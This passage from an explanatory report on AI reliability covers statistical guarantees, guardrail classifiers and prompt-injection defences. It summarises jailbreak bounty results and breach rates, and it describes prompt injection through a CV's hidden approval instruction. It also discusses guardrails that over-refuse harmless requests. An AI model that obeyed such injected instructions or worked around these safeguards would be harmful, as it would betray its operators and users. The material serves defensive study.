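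A 90% guarantee for each separate input would be far more useful, but no practical method can provide one without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves this for data in which every exact input has zero probability of occurring. A method with that guarantee for every possible distribution would have to include each class in its prediction sets at least 90% of the time, whether or not the class was correct. With ten kinds of sign, the sets would contain at least nine on average. When the prediction is a number, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that the interval would have infinite expected length. These limits arise because the calibration photographs almost certainly don't include the exact new image, and if the data could follow any pattern at all, the labels of similar images provide no information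 about the new image's label.

Engineers can get a partial solution by calibrating separately for groups they choose in advance, such as day and night. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee if it has enough labelled examples. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) is part of research on other compromises between the average guarantee and the impossible one.

### Shifted data and chosen inputs

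The rule of three, learning-theory bounds and conformal prediction all assume that new inputs come from the same source as the data. Suppose the sign classifier misreads every sign in heavy snow, and one in 100,000 photographs from the test source shows heavy snow. About 90% of test runs with 10,000 photographs would contain no such image. On a snowy day, the classifier could misread every sign, and the conformal sets could all leave out the correct label too.

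Kaur states that no number of passed tests puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate under a different distribution unless something links that distribution to the one used in testing. One possible link, as with the VCAS collision-avoidance network, is a limit on how much more common any input can be in use than in testing. If no input is more than ten times as common, 10,000 tests without a failure still limit the failure rate in use to 0.3%. This limit no longer holds if an attacker keeps sending one input on which the model fails.

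Benchmarks for language models don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The difference may not matter if the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

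### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee that holds, within limits, even when an attacker chooses the input, because the randomness comes from noise that the defender adds. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the standard version, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs an ordinary classifier on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class predicted for the most copies.

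Suppose the ordinary classifier answers "stop" on a share p of all possible noisy copies. Moving the original image slightly moves the whole cloud of copies slightly, so the share can't fall suddenly. It falls fastest if the images classified as "stop" all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker heads straight for that boundary. The distance to it is

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Until the attacker has moved the image that far, more than half the copies still vote "stop". No other arrangement is worse for the defender, so r is a certified radius. The version that Cullen and colleagues give also uses the share of the runner-up class, which can make the radius larger.

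With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16, measured as Euclidean distance with colour values from 0 to 1. An attacker could use that distance to change one colour value from 0 to 1, or to change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by 0.003, which is less than one colour level (1/255, or about 0.004).

The method is therefore poorly suited to attacks that change every pixel of a large image. If each value can change by up to 8/255, the altered image can be a Euclidean distance of about 12 from the original, ten times the certified radius. For the small images in CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 2/255, the maximum distance is only 0.43, which smoothing can cover.

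#### The cost of estimating p

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The calculation is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. If the model assigns all n noisy copies to the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 1 − 6.9/n, because ln 1,000 is about 6.9. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the largest radius the defender can certify is about 1.9. Doubling that radius at the same noise level would take around 5 × 10^14 copies.

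More noise increases the radius too, but it makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained the ordinary classifier on noisy images to offset this. Later researchers put a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of the classifier.

*LipNeXt* (2026) names two drawbacks of smoothing. A small share of certificates, usually below 0.1%, may be false, and each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. The paper considers the first drawback disqualifying for security-critical uses. That seems too strict, because when every noisy copy of the image gets the same class, reducing the risk of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies. The number of runs is a more serious obstacle for a car that has to read signs as it drives.

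Recent work tries to reduce the computation that sampling requires. LipNeXt avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change, as GloRo nets do, and extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make smoothing faster. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead extends smoothing to models that read images and write text. Smoothing counts votes, so it first needs a way to sort these models' replies into classes.

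Like the robustness certificates in earlier sections, all of these concern stability rather than correctness.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

Language models usually pick their words at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

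Sampling 10,000 replies for every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They sample from a version of the model that they have altered to be less safe, then correct for the alteration. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Each time it appears, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 100 such replies, which add up to a tenth of a failure. Dividing by the thousand samples gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by devoting more of their samples to partly written replies that seem likely to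 end in failure.

#### Measuring the effect of safety training

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) observe in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini produced no case of misgrading in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, its misgrading rate could still be as high as about one in 930, by the rule of three.

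A method called ALE compares a model before and after safety training and extends the difference backwards until failures become common. In one example, the altered model wrote insecure code in 124 of 1,024 attempts. ALE measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly it is changing, then extrapolates along a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate the real model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of the other four, one was five times too high and another was eight times too low.

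Importance sampling did much worse on some of the same tasks. In one case its estimate was nearly 80 times too low, because the amplified model rarely made the same mistakes as the real model. ALE avoids that problem but assumes the line stays straight where nobody has measured it. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on only one model, Qwen3-8B, and only on short pieces of code.

These methods produce estimates rather than upper limits, and an estimate can be badly wrong without warning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 in small models. Some methods gave an estimate of zero because they never found an input that caused the event. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

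#### Proved lower limits

Researchers can prove a lower limit on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt, but a guarantee of safety needs an upper limit, and so far that is only a statistical estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches the tree of possible replies to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The true probability of harm must be at least that total. For a request about making explosives, the method proved a lower limit of about 4 × 10^−7 for Llama 3.2 3B when the model chose among its ten most likely tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply and gave an upper limit of 5%. The true probability could be anywhere between those figures, which differ by a factor of more than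 100,000.

#### From a few prompts to many

Users also send prompts that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger collection is to produce a harmful output. They measure this probability for each test prompt and track how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−6, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000.

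Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They assumed that the later prompts came from the same source as the first 900 and that attackers did not adapt. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal violates both assumptions. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

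## How do practitioners check inputs and outputs instead?

A limit on a deployed model's average failure rate doesn't show whether to trust a particular answer, so developers check each request and each reply. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) calls this "admission control" and argues that models need it because they answer inputs that nobody has vetted.

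### Refusing by default

Papernot's example is a model that sorts a medical insurer's applicants into three classes: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the insurer submits the records of someone who is nearsighted, a condition outside those classes, the model still has to choose one of the three. Its last step, the softmax function, turns the class scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into probabilities:

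pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

The scores for the three classes always add up to 1, so at least one class gets a third or more. The record is outside L, the set of legal inputs, so even a perfectly trained model would have no right answer to give.

Papernot's remedy comes from fail-safe defaults, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it. For a model, this could mean running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), examining the input and output together, and releasing the output only if the pair passes. Checking who sent the request is not enough, because many services, such as search engines, accept requests from almost anyone.

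The simplest such rule withholds any prediction made with low confidence. But an attacker can often raise the confidence by altering an input so that all the scores grow. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 67%, and multiplying them by five raises it to 99% without changing the ranking. Papernot adds that high confidence shows only that no other class competes with the top one, not that the model's training data is relevant to the input.

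Admission control also needs a policy that defines an acceptable input-output pair, and Papernot considered writing one an open problem. This is the same specification that verification lacks. Developers use partial rules and trained classifiers instead, so a request that passes every check still isn't a certified input.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a hospital uses AI to prepare requests for an insurer to approve medical scans. A clerk enters the patient's age and a procedure code, and attaches a doctor's letter. A risk classifier scores the patient's records, then a language model reads the letter and the insurer's policy and drafts the request. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a real insurance-approval system that looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in a fixed order. The hospital in this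 example uses more checks than most systems would.

#### Is the form valid?

The system first compares the form with a schema, a list of the expected fields and their permitted values. The age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and the procedure code might have to appear on the current list. Checking these rules takes almost no time, but an outdated schema rejects valid requests.

Developers can write the schema's limits themselves or infer them from training data. TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine learning software project, offers a tool that compares statistics of new data with the schema and reports anomalies. Developers then correct the data, or update the schema if the anomaly is a legitimate change, such as a new procedure code.

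Some faults show up only across many records. One team at Google found that a text feature arrived in lower case in live data but in camel case (likeThis) in the training data, because separate programs had prepared the two. Each value looked reasonable, but the model had learned from different spellings. Adding a lower-casing step to training measurably improved the model. A simple test for this kind of mismatch raises an alarm if any value's share of the records has changed by more than, say, ten percentage points since training.

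Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, warn that input errors can cancel out the benefits of better algorithms. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, hundreds of product teams at Google used the paper's validation system to check several petabytes of data a day. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* notes that developers commonly replace missing values with defaults, which can change predictions unexpectedly. If the hospital's software enters 0 for a missing age, the form passes the range check and the risk classifier treats the patient as a newborn.

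Ordinary web applications need similar checks. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) uses a list of 16 input-validation practices from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. One is to check data on the server, since an attacker can bypass checks that run in the browser. Another is to neutralise characters that other software might interpret as part of a command.

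#### Is the patient unlike the training data?

An input with a valid form can still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on. Papernot describes Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method that finds the training examples whose internal representations (the values inside the network) are closest to the new input's. If nearly all of them have the predicted label, the prediction has strong support. If their labels are mixed, the system can reject the input or pass it to a person.

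The nearest records might all be labelled "low risk" even if none closely resembles the new patient, so a system may also need a limit on distance. Developers can set either limit using ordinary records not used in training. A limit that rejects 1% of those records will reject about 1% of similar requests in use. That rate doesn't show what share of unusual inputs the check will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unusual. The search also takes time and requires the hospital to keep its training data, or at least the representations, available.

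#### Does the text contain an attack?

The language model reads the doctor's letter, which could contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material given to the model. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Many systems run a separate classifier on incoming text to detect prompt injections, jailbreaks or both.

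Llama Guard, one of the better-known guardrails, is a language model that screens the inputs and outputs of conversations, according to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026). *Fence* (2026) trained much smaller language models on synthetic examples to detect off-topic requests and prompt injection in financial applications. These models cost less than guardrails built on large models and were more accurate in the developer's own tests.

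These classifiers usually return a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more attacks but refuses more harmless requests. The system can also use the score to decide which replies to check. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail with an input threshold of 0.50 that checked the model's reply only when the input score fell in an intermediate range. Most requests then avoid the delay of a second check.

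*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats this choice as a statistical problem. The guardrail is a language model whose system prompt determines how strict it is. The method looks for the prompt that lets through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of attacks it misses below a level the user sets, and it certifies that limit using a finite sample.

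By the rule of three, a fixed guardrail must catch all of about 300 randomly chosen attacks before a developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1%. A developer who tries 20 prompts and keeps the best one needs a limit on the miss rate that holds for all 20. A simple correction divides the 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the number of attacks needed to about 600. Neither test covers attacks that use a newly invented method.

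#### How developers build a learned guardrail

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how to build one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop a language model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They built their classifiers as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language that lists permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The permitted categories help to prevent needless refusals.
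2. Ask a language model without safety training to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Multiply the examples by translating and rephrasing them and by adding known jailbreak techniques.
4. Have a language model invent further attacks.
5. Add a large collection of harmless requests and replies, then train language models to separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

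When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data. But the rules describe categories in ordinary words, and the classifier learns those categories from examples, so it only approximates what its designers intended, as the sign classifier does.

#### What form may the answer take?

If the request passes, the language model starts to write. The hospital's software needs a recommendation it can process, such as "submit", "ask for records" or "not covered". Constrained decoding can guarantee that form. Before the model picks each token, the decoder removes every token that would break the format and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives "submit" 40%, "not covered" 10% and tokens that break the format 50%, removing those tokens raises "submit" to 80%.

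Restricting a model to a list of permitted answers takes little time compared with running the model, and it needs no threshold. But it recreates Papernot's problem, because the model has to choose from the list even when it would probably have written something else. The list can include "cannot decide", though the model may not choose it when it should.

After the model has written its reply, the software library Guardrails AI can check the format against a schema and try to repair the reply. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for a whole conversation in a language called Colang. These rules, or "rails", can keep the conversation on permitted topics and send text to other checks, such as a filter for personal information. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), which describes both tools, notes that the strength of any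 resulting guarantee depends on how reliable each check is.

#### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Many services show users a reply as the model produces it, so a classifier that checked only the finished reply would act too late. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, after each token, whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the classifier's score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

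The surrounding software also has to act on the classifier's decision. A programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The improved version of this system used 23.7% more computation than the model alone and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say the extra computation and refusals made the system harder to deploy.

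Their replacement, an "exchange classifier", checks each part of the reply together with the request. This helps when a user has asked the model to write in code, because a coded reply can look harmless on its own. They set the classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. It used about 50% more computation than their version of the earlier system.

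They reduced the compute needed with a cascade. A classifier that uses about a third as much compute as the main one screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the main classifier. If running the main classifier once takes 1 unit of compute, screening 100 exchanges takes about 33 units and checking ten of them again takes 10, for a total of about 43 units instead of 100. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to another check, not a refusal. Papernot had suggested a related way to save compute in 2018, with a robust, compute-heavy model for untrusted requests and a lighter one for trusted users.

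The cheap classifier now accounts for 77% of the cost, so any large further saving has to come from replacing it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations (internal values) that the language model computes anyway. For a list of activations a, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(w·a + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ converts any number into a probability. A single odd token could produce a false alarm, so training averages the values of w·a + b over a run of consecutive tokens. With values of −3, −3, 5 and −3, the third token alone would give a probability of 99%, but the average, −1, gives 27%.

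The table shows how much computation each system used relative to the exchange classifier. Part of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software.

| System | Relative computation |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | about 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 100 |
| Two-stage cascade | about 19 |
| Cascade with linear probes | less than 2.5 |

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. These results cover one narrow group of harms. A content classifier for the hospital would have to detect other things, such as another patient's details.

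#### Do the sources support the reply?

The draft request might claim that the policy covers knee scans after six weeks of pain when the policy requires twelve. A harm classifier isn't designed to catch this error. A grounding check compares the reply with the documents the model was given, usually by using another model to score how well the documents support the reply. The developer sets the lowest acceptable score, ideally after comparing scores with human judgments on past cases. The check usually needs a complete sentence or reply, so it delays the answer. It also can't detect that the policy document is out of date.

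Cloud companies now sell such checks with other guardrails. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products, five of which have open-source versions. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails combines filters for content, forbidden topics and personal information with attack detection and grounding checks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields scans users' prompts and documents for attacks, and a preview version can also scan text that outside tools return to certain AI agents.

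A language model that scores another model's work is often called an "LLM judge". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's scores with human labels on a representative sample, and deciding in advance how much agreement to require. For continuous scores, a correlation above 0.7 might be enough. It also advises against letting a model judge its own work or using a judge as the final authority on high-stakes decisions. Developers should repeat the comparison whenever the provider updates the judge model, because its behaviour can change.

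#### When does a person decide?

If the support score is too low, the system can abstain and pass the case to a nurse. Pan and colleagues found this arrangement in two of the systems they studied, including the one for insurance approvals. A judge scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-scoring ones, and the team also checks a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

The random sample matters because a faulty judge may give high scores to wrong answers. Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 requests a day and sends the 100 with the lowest scores to nurses. Checking 5% of the other 900 means reviewing 45 more. If all 45 are right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6.7% for the error rate among the high-scoring answers. After 20 days without an error, the limit falls to about 0.33%, provided the system and its requests haven't changed. Raising the score needed for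 automatic approval would probably let fewer errors through but give the nurses more work.

Human review causes the longest delays, but many organisations can accept them. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Only five of the 20 systems they studied in depth had to respond in real time. Two of those handled spoken conversations, where even a short pause is disruptive.

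### What teams actually use

Pan and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of these practices, between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 valid survey responses, of which 86 concerned AI agents in production or pilot use. An agent here is a system that uses a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. Only 31 of those respondents answered the question about how they evaluate their agents, and they could choose several methods:

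- 74% relied on people to check outputs.
- 52% used LLM judges.
- 42% used fixed rules.

With so few answers, the margin of error on the 74% is about 15 percentage points. The researchers also recruited part of the sample through their professional networks, and the figures cover evaluation during development as well as checks on live outputs. Still, the interviews support the survey result, since every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human review. Pan and colleagues think fixed rules were less common because tasks such as customer support need judgments that a format check can't make.

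The teams also limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Six of the interviewed teams gave agents read-only access, so an agent investigating a fault could write a report but couldn't change the system. Three kept agents in isolated or simulated environments.

A survey of over 300 security professionals, described in Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026), suggests that dedicated checks on inputs and outputs are still far from universal. Respondents most often protected AI with general-purpose security tools they already had, and least often with products made for AI. Prompts, retrieved documents and agents' memory were among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls, although they were among those that worried respondents most.

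According to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls report finds*, a Check Point survey found that 17% of organisations had broadly deployed runtime controls such as input validation and output filtering. Darktrace's *Chapter 1* reports a survey of more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries, in which 34% said their organisation used prompt filtering or other input and output controls. The two figures are compatible, since an organisation can use a filter without deploying it broadly. Check Point and Darktrace both sell security products, so they benefit from findings that show gaps.

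Published advice on these safeguards is also more common than evidence that they work, at least for AI-written code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, counted 272 mentions of safeguards such as automated tests and human review. Of these, 149 were recommendations, 85 described safeguards in use, and 38 included an empirical evaluation.

### Official advice

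David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the centre's advice on prompt injection in December 2025. It starts by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website might ask for a name and insert the answer into a database command. If an attacker types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it. The established fix, a parameterised query, sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as an instruction.

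A language model receives its instructions and the doctor's letter as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design enforces a boundary between them. Marking the letter as data or training the model to prioritize its instructions makes prompt injection harder. But David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and advises distrusting any product that claims to "stop" it. A list of forbidden phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

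The NCSC therefore mainly recommends limiting the damage with ordinary, deterministic software that restricts what the system can do. One rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a doctor outside the hospital can't open other patients' records, so the model shouldn't be able to either while it reads that doctor's letter.

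OWASP's guidance has also moved towards limits on what models can do. Its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models still puts prompt injection first (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). "Excessive agency", giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than is safe, rose from sixth to third (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent*). OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard alongside the list.

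*OWASP Top 10 for LLM (2026)是什麼？* (chichi0513, 2026) gives the tenth risk on the list as improper output handling, which occurs when other software uses a model's output without handling it safely. In the hospital example, the insurer's database should validate the draft request as strictly as a form from a stranger, because text in the doctor's letter may have influenced the request.

David C also recommends recording enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and every use of an outside tool. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. The NCSC advises that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures.

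## How reliable are guardrails?

The risk that remains after these checks depends on how often the guardrails are wrong. Many guardrails are themselves trained models, so they have the same problem as the models they check, which is that no one has yet proved which inputs they handle correctly. To prove that a harm classifier works, a verifier would need an exact definition of a harmful request, which is no easier to write than an exact definition of a picture of a stop sign.

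The second model can still help, because judging a request is often easier than answering it. But the second model may fail on the same inputs as the first. Suppose an insurer covers knee scans after twelve weeks of pain, or after six with a specialist's referral. If the hospital's language model misses the referral, a judge built on the same model may miss it too and approve the draft.

### Why most flags can be wrong

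Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 flags, about 16%, are right. Harmless requests are so common that a small error rate on them produces more flags than all the harmful requests together. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the guardrail catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

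hc / (hc + (1 − h)f).

Catching every harmful request would raise this share only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 66%.

Test sets can hide the problem because they usually contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does. If half the requests were harmful, 99.5% of the same guardrail's flags would be right. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that 97% of one guardrail's flags and 99% of another's were right on a benchmark. Those figures don't show what share of flags would be right in ordinary use. According to the same paper, a common cause of false alarms is that guardrails react to alarming words regardless of context.

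### Choosing which mistakes to make

When Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many false alarms so that fewer attacks would get through. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

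The classifiers initially blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so a false alarm usually meant a weaker answer rather than no answer.

Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Raising the threshold would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have let more harmful requests through, whereas retraining can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" flags harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much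 of the reduction came from distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately.

### What developers have measured

The most detailed tests come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. In one test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of their Constitutional Classifiers, for rewards of up to $15,000. Each participant had to find a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

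The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version and tested it automatically on attacks excluded from its training data. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. This version caused the increases mentioned in the previous section, of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computation. The strong result against human attackers came from the stricter prototype, so it would be a mistake to combine it with the practical version's small increase in refusals.

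Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four complete systems. They counted a breach as serious if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
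| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system has the lowest breach rate, but the counts are too small to show that it is the strongest. The first and last systems had 14 breaches in total. If they were equally strong and each attempt were independent, the last would have had at most one of these breaches about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in their underlying models, questions and rewards. The evidence for lower computation and fewer needless refusals is much firmer because it comes from large amounts of traffic.

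Skilled attackers can still defeat strong guardrails by adapting to them. Experts outside the reward programme did this to the two-stage cascade after substantial effort.

#### Tests with and without resistance

A guardrail's score depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to evade it. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when the tester made no attempt to get around them. An automated attacker with up to 400 turns succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Anthropic described most of the tasks as simple and said it had not seen successful attacks on more realistic ones.

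According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the successor, Fable 5.1, got a perfect score on a test of how many harmful hacking requests its classifiers flagged, so that test can no longer show whether the next version is better. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 against the automated attacker and wrongly blocked fewer defensive coding tasks. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used its own automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. By the rule of three, zero failures on 100 questions is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be "perfectly robust".

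#### Results that depend on the test set

Guardrails from other developers often make many more mistakes. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and singled out PolyGuard-8B as one of the better balanced. It missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, the service in the earlier example would get about 91,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The benchmark's safe prompts are probably harder to classify than ordinary requests, so the real number of false alarms might be lower.

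On the same benchmark, Google's ShieldGemma models were far more likely to flag safe content than to miss unsafe content. But in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) gave one of these models 1,097 jailbreak prompts, and it let 79% through. A guardrail can therefore look too strict on one set of prompts and too lenient on another.

Where a guardrail sits in a system also affects its error rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for AI systems that plan physical actions. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived, but 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. A plausible reason is that verbs in a detailed plan, such as "cut" in a plan for making a sandwich, look more dangerous out of context.

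Such false alarms made the agents less useful. The agent completed 61.87% of the safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.20% with Llama Guard checking its perceptions, and only 45.15% with EMBGuard checking a written plan. Showing EMBGuard an image of the scene as well raised this to 50.67%, but the benchmark suggests that the image made warning signs less prominent, so more attacks got through. Some guardrails were very slow, and RoboSafe made the agent take about 20 times as long.

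#### Who refused?

Training also teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, so a guarded system's refusals can come from the model or the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that published results usually count both kinds together. When they counted them separately, the guardrail accounted for none of the refusals in one setting, 41–45% in another and 99% in a third, although a results table would have described all three settings identically.

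In one comparison, a system with one guardrail refused all 100 requests, and a system with another refused 91 of 100. The first guardrail blocked 99 requests itself, but the second blocked none, so the model made all 91 refusals. A buyer who put the second guardrail in front of a more compliant model would get almost no protection from it on such requests.

The testing software caused part of the problem by using one field for both the text the attacker sent and the benchmark's record of the request. A guardrail could therefore receive text in a test that it would never receive in use. Counting guardrail blocks separately from model refusals needs no extra runs, because the model never replies to a request that the guardrail blocks.

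### When a second layer helps

Sharma and colleagues compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a second slice may cover them. How much the second layer helps depends on how much its holes overlap with those in the first.

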